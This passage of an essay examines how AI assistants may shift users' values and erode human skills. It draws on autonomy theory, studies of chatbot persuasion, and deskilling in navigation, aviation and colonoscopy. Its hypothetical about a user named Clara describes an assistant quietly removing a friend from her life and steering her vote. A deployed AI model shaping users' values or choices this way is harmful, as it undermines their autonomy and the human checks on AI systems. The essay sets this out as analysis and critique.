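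Some of the change might have happened without the chatbot, because people who give an extreme rating once often give a more moderate one the next time. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so the two effects are hard to separate. The comparison cases started near the middle on average, so they can't easily show how much ratings would have moderated anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The study is still small, and it covers judgments of particular acts, which are narrower than the "moral values" in its title.

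Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for changes in people's values that nobody was trying to cause. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The others read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the readers, those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

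The two results aren't directly comparable, because Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts each time, while Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a new dilemma. So they don't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and accidental influence fades. Neither experiment shows whether small shifts would fade each time or add up in someone who consults an assistant every day for years.

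Neither experiment tested whether people came to accept less influence. Someone can change their mind about nepotism and still insist on having a vote. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the shift came mainly from values that include personal success and power, which gives little reason to think people were becoming submissive. A weaker concern for others might make people less willing to organise, but that would need a separate test.

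An experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite suggests how to run a version of Lukes's test. Before the 2018 US elections, researchers randomly chose some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. These people followed the news less, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. Researchers could similarly ask a random group of regular AI users to go without their assistants for several months, and see whether they became more likely to attend public meetings, appeal against decisions or ask for a citizens' panel. This would be only a modest version of the test, since the institutions around the participants would still be using AI.

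## When a preference shaped by AI is still a person's own

If people who gave up their AI assistants for several months began to ask for a citizens' panel, this would suggest the assistants had changed what they wanted, but it would not show that their new preferences were any more their own than the old ones. Every preference has outside causes, including parents, schools, friends, advertising and luck. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, therefore try to say which outside causes make a preference less a person's own.

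The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. Sharma and colleagues rely on an authenticity condition when they count inauthentic value judgments as disempowering. In one of their examples, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment about it. The comment may misstate what the person values, but their values haven't changed. It is harder to say what, if anything, has gone wrong when AI has influenced the values too.

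### One user and six tests

Suppose Clara asks an AI assistant to recommend novels. She likes its choices, so she lets it pick her news as well. Later it arranges her social life. She gives low ratings to evenings with Tom, an old friend who argues with her about politics, and the assistant stops suggesting them. After five years it also tells her how to vote, and she follows its advice. She has lost interest in politics and rarely thinks of Tom, but she hasn't connected either change with the assistant. When her sister asks whether the arrangement bothers her, Clara thinks it over and says she is happy with it.

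Six philosophers have proposed tests that apply to her. In simplified form, they are:

| Philosopher | Test |
|---|---|
| Harry Frankfurt | The person wholeheartedly wants this desire to be the one that moves them to act |
| Gerald Dworkin | The person can reflect critically on the desire and accept it or try to change it, and nobody has undermined that ability |
| John Christman | The person would not feel alienated from the desire after reflecting, without distortion, on how it arose |
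| Alfred Mele | Nobody instilled the desire by bypassing the person's capacities to control their own mental life, leaving them practically unable to give it up |
| Natalie Stoljar | The desire does not rest on false and oppressive norms |
| Marina Oshana | The person has real power and authority over the important choices in their life |

Frankfurt's theory is strictly about free will, but writers on autonomy have adopted it. His test relies on higher-order desires, or desires about one's other desires. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but want not to act on the craving. Clara has no such conflict, so she passes. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a similar case, the Deferential Wife, who adopts her husband's tastes and choice of guests and gives her own interests less weight than his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*,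 Andrea Westlund points out that this wife also seems wholehearted. Many feminists refuse to call her autonomous and conclude that Frankfurt's test is too weak.

Dworkin at first required people to identify with their desires too. But many traits are authentically a person's own even though the person doesn't fully approve of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that, partly in response to such objections, he came to require only that people be able to ask whether they identify with a desire. Clara raised that question when her sister asked. She meets Dworkin's later requirement unless something interfered with her reflection, even though she reflected without knowing why she had stopped seeing Tom.

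Christman's test takes account of that missing history. Clara's sister might show her the assistant's logs, and Clara would learn that she used to decide her vote after long arguments with Tom and that the assistant dropped him because of her own ratings. If she then can't accept the change as part of her life story, her indifference to politics is not her own, even though she approved of it an hour earlier. If she accepts the change and says she had outgrown Tom anyway, the indifference is her own. The test is hypothetical, so it applies even if nobody shows her the logs, though nobody would then learn the result.

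Mele compares two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann chose her hard-working life after much thought. Beth was more easygoing until brainwashers gave her Ann's values overnight, and she now approves of them as fully as Ann does. Mele argues that only Ann's values are authentically her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise hers. Clara's history is more mixed. She read the novels and could tell whether she liked them, so her new taste in fiction came from her own judgment. But the assistant removed Tom from her life without giving her anything to judge. If that caused her indifference to politics, and she can't now get rid of it, the indifference fails Mele's test. It could fail even if the logs didn't bother her, because her lack of concern might itself be a result of the indifference.

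Frankfurt, Dworkin, Christman and Mele all defend forms of procedural autonomy, the view that a preference is one's own if it passes a test of reflection or of how it was formed, whatever its content. Stoljar and Oshana think passing such a test isn't enough. In 2000 Stoljar discussed a study of women in California who had taken risks with contraception. Many had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages, but some of the disadvantages came from norms, such as the idea that respectable women don't plan to have sex. Stoljar argued that a preference based on such a norm is not autonomous, however carefully the woman reflected. On this view, Clara's preference for delegating her vote is autonomous if she wants to save time, but not if she has absorbed the idea that women like her have no business judging politics.

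Oshana looks at Clara's circumstances as well as her attitudes, and requires "de facto power and authority" over choices that affect the direction of her life. Clara has this power if she can ignore the assistant on election day, ring Tom, and cancel her subscription without losing much. She lacks it, whether or not she approves, if the company controls her contacts and her employer insists that she use the assistant. Of the six tests, Oshana's is the closest to a test of influence, but it still concerns one person at a time. A million people could each keep the power to overrule their assistants, never use it, and together let one company decide an election.

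Critics object that substantive theories like Stoljar's and Oshana's favour some ways of life over others. Under such a theory, somebody who freely enters a strict religious order might not count as autonomous. Examples are unlikely to settle the matter, because feminist theorists disagree about the cases they use to test their theories (Khader 2020). Some accept that a woman who endorses wifely submission after reflection can be autonomous, and others reject any theory that allows it.

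Part of the disagreement may be about what the concept is for. Uma Narayan treats a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired or coerced. This standard is sensible for limiting what a state may do to Clara for her own good, but much less useful for deciding whether the company that made her assistant has treated her well.

### When the assistant also taught her to reflect

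Now suppose that every Sunday for five years the assistant has asked Clara to review her week and keep whatever made her feel calm. She has come to judge all her preferences by that test. Politics and Tom both upset her, so she was bound to approve of a life without them.

Clara's case illustrates the regress objection to Frankfurt. If her desire is her own because she endorses it, the endorsement presumably has to be her own too. If a further endorsement makes it hers, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. Adding levels doesn't help, because the influence that produced the desire could also have produced every endorsement.

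Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the regress with a decisive commitment. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This ends the regress, since an absence of restlessness isn't another desire that needs endorsing. But it doesn't help us decide whether Clara's preferences are her own, because the Sunday exercises have trained her not to be restless.

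*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's kind of reply, which concerns how a person's desires fit together, with the procedural reply of Dworkin, Christman and Mele. They treat Clara's reflection as her own unless something distorted it, so she doesn't need to endorse her way of reflecting. That also ends the regress, but it requires an account of what counts as distortion. A teacher who shows pupils how to spot a bad argument also shapes the way they reflect. To explain why the Sunday exercises are worse, Christman needs a standard other than Clara's approval.

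One plausible standard is whether a method of reflection lets people notice reasons against their present view. The teacher's lessons do, while the calmness rule screens out any upsetting reason. Bernard Berofsky and others make the ability to respond to reasons central to autonomy, and this standard has the advantage that other people can check whether it is met. Clara's sister could tell her that the candidate she voted for plans to close her hospital. If Clara wonders whether she voted wrongly, her reflection still works in at least one respect. If she says that the news spoils her calm and puts it out of her mind, her reflection has failed to respond to a reason against her vote.

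Westlund proposes a more social check. She allows that women can authentically commit themselves to norms that subordinate them, as long as they are answerable to others for that commitment. Clara would have to be ready to explain why calm should decide her vote. This avoids the regress because the challenge comes from another person rather than from a higher level of desire. But Clara could ask the assistant for an excellent explanation and read it out, so her sister should probably ask when Clara can't consult it.

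### Growing up with an assistant

If Clara had used the assistant since she was three, there would be no earlier Clara who enjoyed arguing with Tom, and nobody could say it had changed her.

Most of the tests apply in much the same way to a person whom an assistant has influenced since she was a toddler. Frankfurt and Dworkin ask how she relates to her desires now, Stoljar asks what norms lie behind them, and Oshana asks what power she has. Christman asks her to reflect on her history, and she has one to reflect on, although most of the records of it belong to the assistant. Mele's test is harder to apply because it asks whether an influence bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values, and a toddler barely has that capacity. The important question is whether the assistant left room for her judgment as that capacity developed.

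Parents also give children values before the children can assess them, yet most people accept that a person's values can still be their own. The philosopher Annette Baier called people "second persons" because others formed and cared for them first. Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that what enables people to be autonomous "is not isolation, but relationships". If upbringing can make people autonomous, a defender of the assistant may ask why AI, which might be better informed and more patient than most parents, couldn't do the same.

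The best replies rely on features that good upbringings usually have and an assistant might lack. A child's mother, grandfather, teacher and best friend disagree with one another, which teaches her that people can question a view. An assistant that also chose her books and friends could remove most of that disagreement. Parents lose influence as their children quarrel with them, leave home and usually outlive them, but an assistant can stay for life and keep adjusting. Even a very bad family harms only a few children, while one company could push millions of people in the same direction through its assistant.

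These differences depend on the design of the assistant and on the family. A closed religious community may expose a child to fewer opinions than an assistant that recommends authors who disagree. The comparison with upbringing therefore defeats the objection that values shaped by AI can never be one's own, but it doesn't show that any particular assistant is like a good parent. In a family, it is a good sign if the grown children can disagree with the people who raised them. This sign is hard to interpret with an assistant that adapts to its user. If Clara never disagrees with it, it may have taught her what to think, or it may have learned to agree with her.

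### Noticing that values have moved

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply the historical approach to people such as doctors and hiring managers who use AI to help them decide. They argue that a doctor can lose autonomy in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. Decisions that fit her present values aren't enough for autonomy if AI changed those values without her knowledge. Since philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, Buijsman and colleagues propose only the basic condition that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her central commitments.

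They cite two experiments from 2023. In one, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making more errors after the researchers took the system away. In the other, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased towards one side. Their posts tended to favour that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion.

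But most participants could presumably have recognised the bias if someone had pointed it out, so these shifts might meet the basic condition even where participants didn't notice the bias themselves. The experiments were also short, and they measured errors in a task and an opinion about social media, not people's central commitments.

Buijsman and colleagues want systems to include "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and think. Clara's assistant might have had to ask before it dropped Tom. They also want systems to adapt to different users' values, so that users don't have to adapt to the system. To protect people's skills, they prefer to give people and AI independent tasks. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, examined the images separately, which saved work and improved cancer detection.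 Clara could similarly choose a candidate before she sees the assistant's choice.

Buijsman and colleagues accept that friction needs more testing. They also leave open how anyone could tell authentic values from manipulated ones after large-scale manipulation. Adaptation could make this problem worse, because an assistant that adapted to Clara in the fifth year would be serving values it had helped give her.

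### Advisers that follow a person's aspirations

A system could instead adapt to the person its user hopes to become. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalised adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of their "aspirational self". The adviser tries to narrow the gap between them. But aspirations change, which creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that accepts every change will go along with excuses, while one that holds people to their original aspirations will hinder real growth. For example, when a lapsed vegetarian denies wanting to give up meat, the adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, they may have changed their mind, or they may be excusing weakness of will.

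Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which user and adviser give each other reasons and the user decides. The adviser asks for a fuller explanation when a change is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated. Lang also argues that nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial adviser, which seems to rule out Clara simply following orders.

The extra scrutiny of abrupt changes would probably have missed her, though, because she handed over her novels, then her news, then her evenings, in small steps that each had a sensible reason. An adviser could detect the drift by comparing her fifth year with her first, and Lang does want it to compare behaviour over time. But somebody has to decide how far back it looks. Lang argues that users can't coherently personalise the method an adviser uses to accept or challenge changes, since a revised method would undermine the authority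 that approved the revision. That leaves developers largely in charge of how far back the adviser looks.

Lang also considers the risk that the adviser's account of a person's aspirations becomes self-fulfilling because people trust it more than their own judgment. Lang replies that advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already influence everyone, often with less consent, and recommends that advisers influence people as little as possible by default. This reply shows that influence alone is no objection, but few friends or advertisers talk to a person every day with a detailed model of who that person wants to be. Lang leaves to future work the design of advisers for people with very little self-insight, who may be the easiest to mislead.

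### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, worries about AI systems that personalise nudges and apply them to almost every decision. Nudges change people's behaviour without changing their options, as when an employer enrols all staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. If each person gets different nudges, people have no shared experience to complain about. They also learn less from making choices for themselves, and societies adapt to change partly through that learning.

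Koralus mentions a 2022 analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found no evidence that nudges work. This weakens both the case for using nudges and the case for alarm about AI's influence, unless a personalised assistant influences people much more than a default on a form does. The experiment in which a chatbot changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks suggests that it might.

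Koralus would prefer AI to prompt inquiry like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions about a subject but lets them reach their own answers. Koralus argues that a judgment changed by a question is still the person's own, whoever asked the question, if it helped the person towards "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it, by their own standards, after considering any question in an appropriate range. People don't have to consider all of these questions, which would be paralysing, but they should respond to the ones that come up.

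For example, a customer in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would choose the same after careful thought. A large sign about today's most popular dishes makes the customer afraid of missing out, so they order something else. The sign may be accurate, and it removes no options, but the customer would abandon the new choice if asked a few questions about what they want from dinner.

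An assistant designed to prompt inquiry might have asked Clara whether she avoided Tom because he was unkind or because he was sometimes right. Before an election, it would raise the main questions that divide the candidates and leave her to answer them. Questions can manipulate people too, so Koralus requires the system itself to seek the truth. Koralus also wants users to control their own assistants, with strong privacy and a market of competing systems. Nobody has yet tested this proposed design, and Clara might find the questions tiresome and switch to an assistant that asked fewer.

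The proposal also depends on which questions belong in the appropriate range. Koralus accepts that no inquiry can fully settle this, because the limits of that inquiry would themselves be open to question. In practice, Koralus relies on communities of truth-seekers, who gradually develop a shared sense of what to ask, but warns that widespread use of decision aids could narrow the criteria by which people judge their choices, including the choice to keep using them. If most members of these communities thought with similar assistants, they might stop asking whether people should delegate their votes at all. Clara's approval would then be in equilibrium because nobody raised the question that might upset it.

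## Skills and judgment lost to earlier technologies

Clara's assistant gradually took over judgments she used to make for herself. People worried about this kind of exchange long before computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing and promises that it will improve memory. Thamus predicts instead that people who can look things up will stop exercising their memories, and will seem wise because they have read a lot, without understanding much of it.

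Later readers noticed writing's effect on memory but left little sign that they regretted it. Julius Caesar wrote in the 50s BC that the druids of Gaul refused to write down their teachings, partly so that pupils would keep exercising their memories, and he agreed that people who rely on writing often stop. About 150 years later, the Roman teacher Quintilian mentioned Plato's complaint, then discussed memory training for students who read and wrote every day. Scholars still trained their memories in the Middle Ages, so writing did not destroy the skill quickly.

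The loss of oral epic composition is better documented. In the 1930s, the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them illiterate, who composed epics thousands of lines long as they performed. Lord later argued that singers lost this ability once they came to think of a song as a fixed text. He could describe the loss because he had heard the singers. Few modern readers would give up books to gain this ability, but since few have ever had it, their contentment is weak evidence about how much was lost.

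### Finding the way in Igloolik

Researchers recorded a more recent change, in Inuit navigation, while many people still had the older skill. Hunters from Igloolik, an Inuit community in the Canadian Arctic, cross snow and sea ice with few landmarks. *Old Routes, New Trails* (Aporta 2003) describes how they travel without maps or compasses. They use 16 bearings named in relation to four winds. Because the wind can shift without their noticing, they rely mainly on snowdrifts shaped by the prevailing wind. Boys learned the landscape by travelling with older hunters, who asked them during tea breaks where places were.

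Satellite navigation (GPS) arrived in the mid-1990s. By 1998 about 40 hunters owned receivers, and 20 to 30 of them were using theirs or learning to. Use grew after 2000, when the United States stopped deliberately adding errors to the signal and accurate handheld units cost less than $500. Hunters valued GPS most in fog and on summer walrus hunts, when a straight course back to camp saves fuel. People who had grown up on the land generally did without it, and skilled hunters used it as a supplement. Younger hunters who knew less relied on it more.

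Elders noticed the danger early. At a meeting in March 2001, they all admired GPS but worried that it could break, that young people would not learn the older skills, and that inexperienced hunters would follow a straight line onto thin ice. One elder, Louis Alianakuluk, described a search for a missing traveller in a blizzard. The leader was following GPS towards rough ridges of ice and possibly the edge of the ice sheet. Alianakuluk took over and used the snowdrifts to guide the party to its destination. He called GPS very useful but said he regretted "the fact that knowledge is going to be lost".

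GPS was only one cause of the change. Inuit in the region had begun moving to permanent settlements in 1959, and their children then spent much of their time at school. Hunters with jobs had to travel at weekends whatever the weather, which made GPS more useful. But GPS also let people travel while paying less attention to the land. Aporta and Higgs wrote in *Satellite Culture* (2005) that the answer provided by a receiver "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment". O'Connor writes in *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* that many of the people who knew most about the older methods were in their seventies or eighties.

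Efforts to preserve traditional navigation began while people who knew it could still teach it. The local research centre taught it alongside GPS, though no formal evaluation of the course exists. *From map to horizon; from trail to journey* (Aporta, 2005) describes a CD-ROM of elders' knowledge that the high school was trying out. By then, rescuers increasingly dealt with young travellers who were lost or stuck and couldn't describe their location over the radio. The recorded regret comes mainly from elders and experienced hunters, not from the younger people who never learned these skills.

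### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy deliberately gave up a similar skill and then restored it. Celestial navigators work out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the Naval Academy cut its course in 1998 after teaching the subject for more than a century. Old sailors protested, but the students were relieved. A skilled navigator can find a position to within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet.

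The Navy ended all training in celestial navigation in the fleet in 2006, brought it back for ships' navigators in 2011 and restored it at the Naval Academy in 2015. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, gives 2006 as the year the academy dropped the subject, perhaps because some teaching continued there after the full course ended.

Neither account mentions a ship that got into trouble because it lacked a sextant. The Navy acted because it thought enemies might attack its electronic systems and because, as one academy instructor put it, "there's no backup". Arneson thinks ordinary causes such as electrical faults and failing satellites are more likely to disable GPS.

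The recovery amounted to only three hours of teaching within a broader course. It was easier because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials. A private foundation that once had more than 500 navigators could no longer help. It had disbanded in 2002, and its founder said that the old navigators had all died.

### Pilots and their autopilots

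Airline pilots still fly by hand for part of most flights, so their skills are more likely to weaken than to vanish. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have warned about this since at least the 1990s. In the best-known accident, in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

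Automation may weaken pilots' thinking skills more than their manual skills. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan its instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising when an instrument had failed. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show how much of this weakness automation caused.

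### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The most discussed evidence that AI weakens an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Afterwards, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others.

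The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Nobody had recorded how long the endoscopists spent looking. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026)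 argues that these last two results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Even with AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Something else, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change so quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The researchers also suggest that doctors used to AI become less focused without it, which is more plausible.

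*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The study counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the trends are comparable with the Polish figures.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
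|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, who may never have come to rely on it. Some of the inexperienced Norwegians did few colonoscopies in the final phase, and they also had more time to improve.

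AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, though the study included only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

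### Learning with an assistant

Most other experiments have tested whether AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place. The results are worst when people can just ask for answers. In a 2025 trial that *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises, about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Students with access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version of the AI that worked more like a tutor largely prevented this harm. The paper also reports data from millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less after ChatGPT appeared.

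Even brief help from AI can affect how people work without it. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen 191 of them had an AI assistant that would supply answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and immediately gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI performed worse and were less persistent than those who hadn't. The sudden removal may have discouraged them, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts.

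In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because people chose whether to ask, weaker solvers may simply have asked more, although the researchers' model allowed for differences in initial ability. The results also suggest that such a loss is easy to miss, because scores with AI overstated how well people later did alone. A teacher or manager who saw only the aided work would have overestimated them.

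Other experiments found no loss of skill, or found a way to reduce the risk. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which AI helped people while they used it and researchers detected no later effect on their skills. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who got feedback prompting them to think about how they were using AI asked for fewer complete answers and did better without AI afterwards. A reward made no difference. The experiment did not reproduce the losses found in earlier studies, possibly because fewer than 40% of learners with ordinary AI ever asked for a complete answer.

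The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on whether people still do the thinking themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that short experiments of this kind don't establish a lasting loss of skill. But pupils who get answers from AI throughout their education may never acquire the skill, and so would not miss it.

### Losing a means and losing a check

People who no longer remember phone numbers have lost a skill, but their phones now do the same job better. It is more serious to lose the ability to tell when a tool is wrong, to refuse to use it, or to replace it, because people then depend on the tool even when it works badly.

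A skill that some people can safely lose may still be useful to others as a check on the technology that replaced it. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of celestial navigation as disempowerment, which is clearly right for a passenger on a ferry. A warship's crew has more reason to keep the skill, because an enemy could jam the GPS signal or send a false one. A 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes celestial navigation as a way to verify GPS and other instruments. A star sight accurate to 1.5 miles is too imprecise to guide a ship into harbour, but it can reveal that a GPS position is 50 miles out.

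Sharma and colleagues' definition covers this case, because a crew that believes a false signal and can't take a star sight is mistaken about where it is. But the definition applies only to people's actual situation, so losing the skill doesn't count as a harm while GPS works. The Navy was preparing for a situation that had not yet happened. To detect before a tool fails that people have lost the ability to check it, one has to ask what they could do if it failed.

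The distinction also applies to the other cases. Alianakuluk could recognise that the GPS course was dangerous and refuse to follow it, which a hunter who knew only GPS could not have done. Pilots who fail to notice a broken instrument have lost a check on their instruments, even if they can still land smoothly.

Not everyone has to keep the skill. A ship may need only one or two people who can use a sextant, provided their knowledge doesn't come from the system they are checking. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital where junior radiologists learn from AI-marked scans while senior ones get out of practice. Both groups then miss the errors the AI misses, and the AI learns from their confirmations. People and AI would agree more and more in the records, even though people had become worse at catching mistakes.

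A similar loss in government would reduce people's influence. Officials who have an AI system draft a benefit office's letters may get worse at writing them without much harm to anyone. But if no official can work out from a file what a claimant is entitled to, nobody can tell whether the system has decided correctly, and nobody competent can hear an appeal.

In practice, it may be hard to stop doing a task and keep the check that doing it provided. Officials may notice that a decision makes no sense only when they try to explain it in a letter. Wu and colleagues found that people who reasoned more for themselves improved more, which suggests that occasional supervision may be a poor way to practise a skill. A skill can also matter for reasons unrelated to checking. Alianakuluk regretted a loss of safety but also a loss of "Inukness", which a reliable receiver would not have made up for.

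### Why regret is an incomplete record

Most of the regret in these cases followed a failure or the fear of one. People in Igloolik became seriously concerned after several fatal and near-fatal accidents. Regulators worried about pilots' errors, and the Navy worried about attacks on GPS. Researchers discovered the decline in Poland because a trial happened to include days with the AI switched off, which gave them a comparison.

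People have little reason to record regret for a lost skill if the tool that replaced it seldom fails, or fails in ways that nobody connects with the missing skill. Suppose 100 skills disappear, 30 of them were valuable checks, and failures expose the loss of five of those 30. People would then record regret for only those five. Anyone who assumed that the other 95 had no value would be wrong about 25 of them.

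When pocket calculators replaced slide rules in the 1970s, engineering may have lost a habit of estimation without anyone noticing. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so engineers had to estimate how big the answer should be. That estimate could also expose a mistake. Engineers who have always used calculators may never have formed the habit, and would have little reason to miss it.

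Recorded regret can also exaggerate a loss. People who have spent decades mastering a skill may overrate it, and elders often think the past was better. Aporta and Higgs doubted that this explained the regret of elders in Igloolik, because those elders had readily accepted snowmobiles and shortwave radio.

The absence of complaints is better evidence that nothing valuable was lost when people would probably have noticed a loss. It is reassuring if a hospital regularly tests its doctors without AI and finds no decline. But if the hospital never switches the AI off, its doctors could lose the ability to check the system without anyone having a reason to complain.

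## Languages and ways of life that descendants no longer miss

Celestial navigation is a small part of a sailor's life, but people use a language in nearly everything they do together. Communities still give up their languages, sometimes within a lifetime. Linguists have interviewed many last speakers and some of their descendants, so there is more evidence about how people feel after losing a language than after losing most technical skills.

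### How a family loses a language

In a common pattern of language loss, grandparents speak a language fluently, their children understand it but answer in the dominant language, and their grandchildren neither speak nor understand it. In *Say No More*, Hitt (2004) describes how this happened to Kawesqar, a language of southern Chile with six remaining speakers, and writes that a healthy language can collapse in two generations, "sometimes without anyone noticing".

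The middle generation's command of the older language varies. According to research summarised in UCLA's *Directions in Research*, the second generation of immigrant families in the United States usually speaks both languages but reads and writes better in English, and the third tends to speak only English. *Language death in Africa* reports that some African communities have changed languages without a half-fluent generation in between.

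Parents often have good reasons for each step in the loss of a family's language. Christopher Kwong, born in New York in 1958, spoke Mandarin until he was five and then couldn't talk to his kindergarten teacher (NPR, 2021). His parents feared he would fall behind, so they stopped speaking Mandarin to him and taught him English. His daughter later set out to learn Mandarin. *Why some voices are not heard* (Watson, 2016) describes a father in Mumbai's Rajasthani community who saw no economic benefit in passing on his language.

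Other parents only postpone teaching the language. Hitt's guide in Chile, Juan Carlos, had devoted his working life to the Kawesqar community, but his three children spoke Spanish and were learning English at a British school. "We are going to teach them later," he said, once the proper books were ready. The Kawesqar dictionary was still years from being finished, and the children were already at the best age to learn.

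Harrison (2007) argues in *When Languages Die* that six- and seven-year-olds often start the shift away from a language because they notice that other people look down on it, and that adults then follow them.

When parents stop teaching their children a language, they affect other families, because a language is less useful to a child when fewer children speak it. Suppose parents in a village will teach the language as long as at least half the village's children speak it. If a few families switch to improve their children's school results and the share falls from 55% to 45%, everyone else has a reason to stop, even if nobody wanted the village to lose its language. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in which firms and ministries hand over work to AI.

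### The dispute in the journal *Language*

*Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), published in the journal *Language*, calls a language "moribund" once children no longer learn it as their mother tongue. Krauss counted 149 of the 187 indigenous languages still spoken in the United States and Canada as moribund, and estimated that about 3,000 of the world's 6,000 languages would disappear during the following century.

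Ken Hale, who had worked on eight languages that later died out, accepted that it was reasonable to ask why this matters, since languages have always disappeared. He replied that in the past this mostly happened among small neighbouring communities whose members spoke several languages, and the grammars of those languages gradually merged. In modern times, he said, politically dominant languages have overwhelmed local ones, and much of the world's cultural and intellectual diversity is disappearing with them.

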